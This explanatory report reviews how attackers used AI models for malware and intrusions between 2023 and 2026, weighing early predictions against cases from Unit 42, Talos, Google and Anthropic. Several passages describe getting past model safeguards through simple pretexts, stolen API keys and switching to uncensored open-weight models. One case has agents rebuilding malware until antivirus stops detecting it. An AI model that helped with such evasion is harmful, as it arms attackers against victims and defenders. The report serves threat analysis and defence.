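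The samples were also listed as hashes, fingerprints that change completely if one byte of a file changes, so searching for them finds only exact copies. If PROMPTFLUX had worked as its author intended, every rewrite would have given a copy a new hash, and the search would have missed nearly all the copies.

Unit 42 also did not show that any of the twelve samples requested code from a model at run time. FunkSec's developers had used AI beforehand, and SecurityWeek pointed out that the behaviour of another sample, a fake component of a Chinese security product, did not depend on AI. Unit 42 had included it because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures. The researchers wrote that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". That fairly describes these samples, but not run-time code generation, in which the code is written during execution.

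A security company also cannot count malware that it fails to recognise. Unit 42's researchers searched customers' machines for known samples and then checked for alerts, so they would have found a known sample that had evaded detection. But a sample that nobody had identified would not have been among the 405. The records also cover only Palo Alto's customers, who may not have included APT28's targets in Ukraine, so a sample's absence from the records is poor evidence that it "never reached a production environment".

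### How the predictions of 2023 have fared

By autumn 2026 there was no sign of the wave of polymorphic malware that a Dark Reading headline had warned of in January 2023. According to TechSpot, Fetterman told Wired that PROMPTSTEAL had made him expect a boom in AI-enabled malware, but about a year later he could find only around nine named families, some of them research demonstrations. He then found about 20 more samples while developing a tool to search for them. Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, said in its *AI, Automation and Attacks* that such campaigns had not had major impacts, though he expected that to change. Criminals have readily adopted AI in general. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that thousands of credentials were compromised in under six hours. But criminals have mostly not adopted malware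 that asks a model for code, much as Hutchins expected.

Malware that attackers wrote with AI in advance gives some support to the narrow claim in CyberArk's post that signatures fail against code nobody has seen before. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress recovered a one-off AI-written script from a break-in that June. The attacker had used it to map the victim's network. Because the script was unique, signatures were ineffective and defenders had to look at behaviour. Google's May report describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that carry large amounts of model-written filler to camouflage the harmful parts. LONGSTREAM's filler includes 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting.

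These cases also make run-time generation look less necessary. An attacker can have a model write unfamiliar code before the attack, test it, and send it to the victim without the infected machine contacting a model.

Contacting a model also leaves traces. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents the tool Talos used to find CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA. CAIRN searches for what a program needs to use a model, such as the service's address, an access key and the text of the request, and can do so from a file's metadata without running the file. Attackers can hide the request text inside the file, but CAIRN also searches sandbox records of what files did, where a request to a model may still show up. In 2023, Shimony had similarly advised companies to watch for unexpected programs contacting OpenAI.

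The critics of 2023 have been right about behavioural detection of malware that AI wrote beforehand. Piazza argued that techniques for breaking into a computer depend on that computer's technology, not the attacker's, which is close to what Field Effect had said about keyloggers. IBM found AI-generated malware in a real intrusion and saw nothing technically new in it. The critics' prediction has not been publicly tested for code generated at run time. Google gave no detection results for PROMPTSTEAL or HONESTCUE, and neither Google nor Unit 42 ran the comparison Field Effect had asked for, between the same malware with and without the model.

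Hutchins had also objected that the scheme relied on the model's provider not blocking it. Google did disable the assets behind PROMPTFLUX. Among newer malware, CLOSEDQUORUM can keep working if one of its four services becomes unavailable, and VOLTA has two backup models. Running a model on the victim's machine would remove the need for a provider, but in March 2026 Unit 42 wrote that attackers were still having significant trouble doing this, and that it knew of no attack in the wild directed by a local model.

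## Whether chatbots make attackers more capable, and whether safeguards stop them

CyberArk's program took an expert to build, but much of the alarm in January 2023 was about beginners. Eleven days before CyberArk's post, the security company Check Point reported that criminals were already using ChatGPT and that many of them had "no development skills at all".

Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) describes three posts on hacking forums. In the first, someone shared a program written with ChatGPT that collects common types of documents from a computer and sends them to the attacker. In the second, a forum member called USDoD posted what he said was his first script, a jumble of encryption functions that OpenAI's model had helped him finish. The third post was about building a black-market website, but the code its author shared only looked up cryptocurrency prices.

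The three cases are weak support for "many", because only USDoD clearly fits the description of a criminal who could not program. The person who posted the document stealer had shared programs before, and Check Point thought he was posting to teach less technical criminals. SC Media reported that Check Point's researchers had found the stealer basic but functional. USDoD's script would have needed corrections before anyone could use it as ransomware.

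In *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that the code "isn't that good, but it's a start", and that it mattered because it gave script kiddies new capabilities.

Hutchins disagreed, partly because of a test of his own. He asked ChatGPT for a program to steal browser cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. The code could not have worked, for several reasons. Hutchins noticed them because he could program and knew how browsers and malware work. He argued in the MalwareTech article that someone who could not program would probably not know how browsers and malware work either, and would have no idea why the code failed.

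Hutchins also thought beginners did not need ChatGPT. They could find thousands of ready-made examples of malware through Google, and forums sold custom malware to people who could not write their own. He usually found an example on Google faster than he could get ChatGPT to produce it. He blamed the forum posts partly on the industry's publicity, and said they came from people selling access to ChatGPT, programmers who wanted attention, and beginners asking why their code did not work.

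Hutchins was right about the quality of the code, but his argument has two gaps. First, a successful criminal can be a poor programmer, as USDoD was, and have plenty of use for code he cannot write. USDoD sold stolen databases and access to companies' networks. Second, antivirus companies can also find the malware that a beginner finds on Google, and they probably already have a signature for it, so code from ChatGPT might be harder to recognise even if it is worse.

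*A Closer Look at ChatGPT's Role in Automated Malware Creation*, published by the security company Trend Micro in November 2023, tested whether GPT-3.5 could produce usable malware without human help. Researchers asked the model for short scripts that each carried out one technique from MITRE's catalogue. It could not produce usable malware unaided, as every script needed changes before it would run properly. Of the scripts, 48% failed to do what the researchers had asked, and another 10% did only part of it. The model did best on scripts that gather information about a computer or network (77% succeeded) and worst on those meant to avoid detection (20%). Trend Micro thought the model would mostly help people who already understood how to make malware, which is close to what Hutchins had said.

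### What better models gave to beginners

Hutchins's premise that the model codes badly was accurate in early 2023 but no longer holds. Coding assistants now run the code they write, read the error messages and try again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A beginner can therefore get a working program without learning what was wrong with the earlier versions. Hutchins's other point, that beginners can get malware elsewhere, does not depend on how well the model codes.

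FunkSec, the ransomware that made up most of Unit 42's twelve samples, is a good test of both. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) traces it to an apparently inexperienced author in Algeria. One member of the group asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. The comments in the group's code were in perfect English, though its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The ransomware worked, but clumsily, calling the routine that encrypts a folder's contents from five places where ordinary ransomware would call it once.

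The group listed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month. The real number was probably much lower. Check Point found that many of the group's datasets came from earlier leaks by political activists, and The Record reported that none of the listed companies it described had publicly confirmed an attack.

Unit 42 dated seven builds of FunkSec to 1–6 January 2025 and took this pace as a sign of AI assistance. The pace alone is weak evidence, and less convincing than the English comments, because a programmer can make a small change and rebuild a program several times in an afternoon.

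FunkSec boasted that only three of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal recognised one version of its ransomware, and Check Point confirmed this. So an inexperienced author, probably with a model's help, had written working ransomware that most antivirus engines missed at first. But at least one EDR product, Cortex XDR, raised an alert for the same file, which appears in Unit 42's list of samples from customers' computers. Unit 42 did not say which part of the product caught it.

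The attacker whose network-mapping script Huntress recovered was not a careful programmer either. According to Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, the attacker logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials on 3 June 2026 and ran the script within minutes. The script tried five ways of finding the network's central server, although a human author would normally have picked one or two. In one of them, the attacker had not replaced the model's placeholder for the server's name. The script also produced a neatly formatted report on the theft, for no obvious reason. Its title included the words "FULLY FIXED", which suggested to Huntress that the attacker had been pasting error messages back into a chatbot until the code ran.

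Huntress concluded that AI lowers the barrier to entry for cybercrime. In this intrusion the barrier was already low, because the attacker had working credentials before the script ran and could have mapped the network with a free tool, although security products detect the popular ones immediately. The rest of the attack followed a familiar pattern. Huntress had similarly described AI-assisted attacks in *Reflecting on AI in 2025* as faster and noisier but "more commodity than novel".

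### What attackers' own logs show

Coding assistants keep records of what their users ask for, and some attackers have accidentally left these records exposed online. In August 2026 Cisco Talos published a study of a large collection of them, from tools that included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos found that what AI could do for attackers depended largely on the skill they already had.

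One attacker with little understanding of programming used a model to build tools for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or service with traffic until it stops working. The attacker already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. But the tools had bugs the attacker could not fix, and the model began refusing to help once the purpose became clear.

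Another person had a model build and run a bulk email system. Talos rated them fairly advanced at running email operations but much weaker at software development. The system sent mail, but throughout the recorded period its messages failed a check that proves where a message came from, and Gmail eventually began limiting them. The model spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems it had caused.

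A French-speaking attacker used AI to turn public research on React2Shell, a serious flaw in some web software, into a system for stealing credentials. Talos judged that this person, too, was better at running intrusions than at programming. The system had a list of 9,180 possible targets and collected information from 54 of them.

These attackers resemble USDoD more than the helpless beginner of the 2023 argument. They knew what they wanted to steal or send and how to make money from it. Programming was the one important skill they lacked, and the model supplied it. Hutchins, by contrast, had assumed that people who could not program would lack the other skills as well.

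People who lacked both kinds of skill got much less. Talos describes someone who kept asking a model to find serious flaws in companies' websites, apparently to claim the rewards companies pay for reporting them, but who could not direct it when it found nothing useful. Skilled attackers built systems that steadily found zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

An assistant could also do a lot of work without achieving its goal. One tried around 1.9 million passwords on a website without finding one that worked. Another carried out more than 4,200 actions for a Chinese-speaking user and found recordings from live surveillance cameras, but failed to take over the server it attacked.

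Talos could only study people careless enough to expose their records, as Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains, and it chose its cases to show a range. The study is therefore good evidence of how AI helps different kinds of attackers, but not of how common each kind is.

A month later Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, drew what sounds like the opposite conclusion. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In its most striking example, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and the attack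 succeeded on at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including information about people's political opinions.

Anthropic argued that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, but it did not establish how much the activist could have done without Claude. Others in the report were plainly not beginners. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, which it said were not typical.

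The two studies are compatible if AI mainly lets a capable person do work that used to take several specialists. That is a large and worrying change, but it is not what Schneier and Gizmodo predicted for script kiddies.

### Attacks that run themselves

In 2023 both sides argued mostly about writing malware. Attackers have since begun using agents to carry out the attack itself. Agents are models that run commands and use the results to choose what to do next.

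In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker had stolen thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account and gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions. Agents then searched for vulnerable systems, collected credentials and dealt with errors. According to CyberInsider, Google considered the techniques old and only the speed and independence new. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the agents let this attacker operate on a scale usually associated with larger groups.

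In September, Google had not yet seen a real attack in which AI did everything from finding a flaw to exploiting it. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described one. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) explains that the hackers' system compares widely used software before and after each security update to work out what the update fixed, then writes and runs an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Data on the hackers' server suggested that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

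People still had to build this system and give it access to models, and it exploited flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. It is most dangerous in the days between an update's release and its installation. Google's claim to have found the first such attack also depends on counting the search for flaws as part of the attack. Talos had already described Hephaestus, a toolkit that went from investigating a victim to establishing lasting access without human help. It had compromised several targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

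Much of what AI produces for attackers still doesn't work. After two flaws in the programming language PHP were patched on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Google found that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. This failure rate is less reassuring than it was in 2023, because an agent can try many exploits at little cost and needs only one to succeed. Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well account for some of the increase, but it's not possible to tell how much from the count alone.

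The case closest to CyberArk's idea is a Russian espionage operation in Anthropic's report. The group's agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, they altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The code changed to stay ahead of detection, the reason Shimony and Tsarfati had given, but only when necessary and before it reached the victim. Crypting services had long sold something similar, and this group had automated it. Anthropic warned that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders could write them. It gave no figures for how long the rebuilt malware survived on victims' computers.

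### Whether safeguards kept up

Hutchins thought better filters would keep attacks out of reach of the least skilled people. In early 2023, OpenAI's API had very little protection against malicious requests.

The companies have done more since then. Trend Micro wrote that it had been extremely easy to get malicious code from ChatGPT at launch, and that OpenAI had added obstacles by November 2023. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY, as it had those behind PROMPTFLUX, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*. Anthropic banned accounts belonging to the Chinese-speaking espionage group and to several criminals. Disabling assets and banning accounts can end an operation, but usually after it has done some damage.

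Refusals seem to hinder beginners most, as Hutchins predicted. An expert can write by hand whatever the model refuses to write. The attacker with the Android televisions got a basic tool before the model started refusing, then needed its help for every repair. Talos also found that models often asked inexperienced bug hunters to prove they had permission to test a website.

Anthropic has gone further with its strongest models by restricting who can use them. Its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on earlier Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging,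 but it covers only what Anthropic detected, and the attackers in the same report conducted espionage and found zero-days with the company's less capable models.

Attackers still get past refusals with pretexts, and Talos found that simple ones were usually enough. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models were "in a tough spot" because professionals who look for vulnerabilities or test companies' defences need the same help. A model that refused every such request would be useless for this work, which is a good argument for approving users in advance.

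Banning accounts works less well when attackers use someone else's. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, and criminals who broke into companies took the companies' AI keys and used them for further attacks. This activity appears to the provider to come from a legitimate customer.

An attacker can also avoid the provider by using an open-weight model. APT28 did this for PROMPTSTEAL, although it relied on a hosting service to run the model. SiliconANGLE reported that a suspected China-linked group ran such models inside cloud accounts it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor the requests. One attacker in the Talos study spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored one. That model found flaws in several apps, and the attacker's agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users from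 one of them.

Developers of open-weight models cannot watch how people use them, but they can try to limit what the models learn. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and made available for download in November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The filtering therefore undid less than a fifth of the improvement, perhaps because hacking draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.
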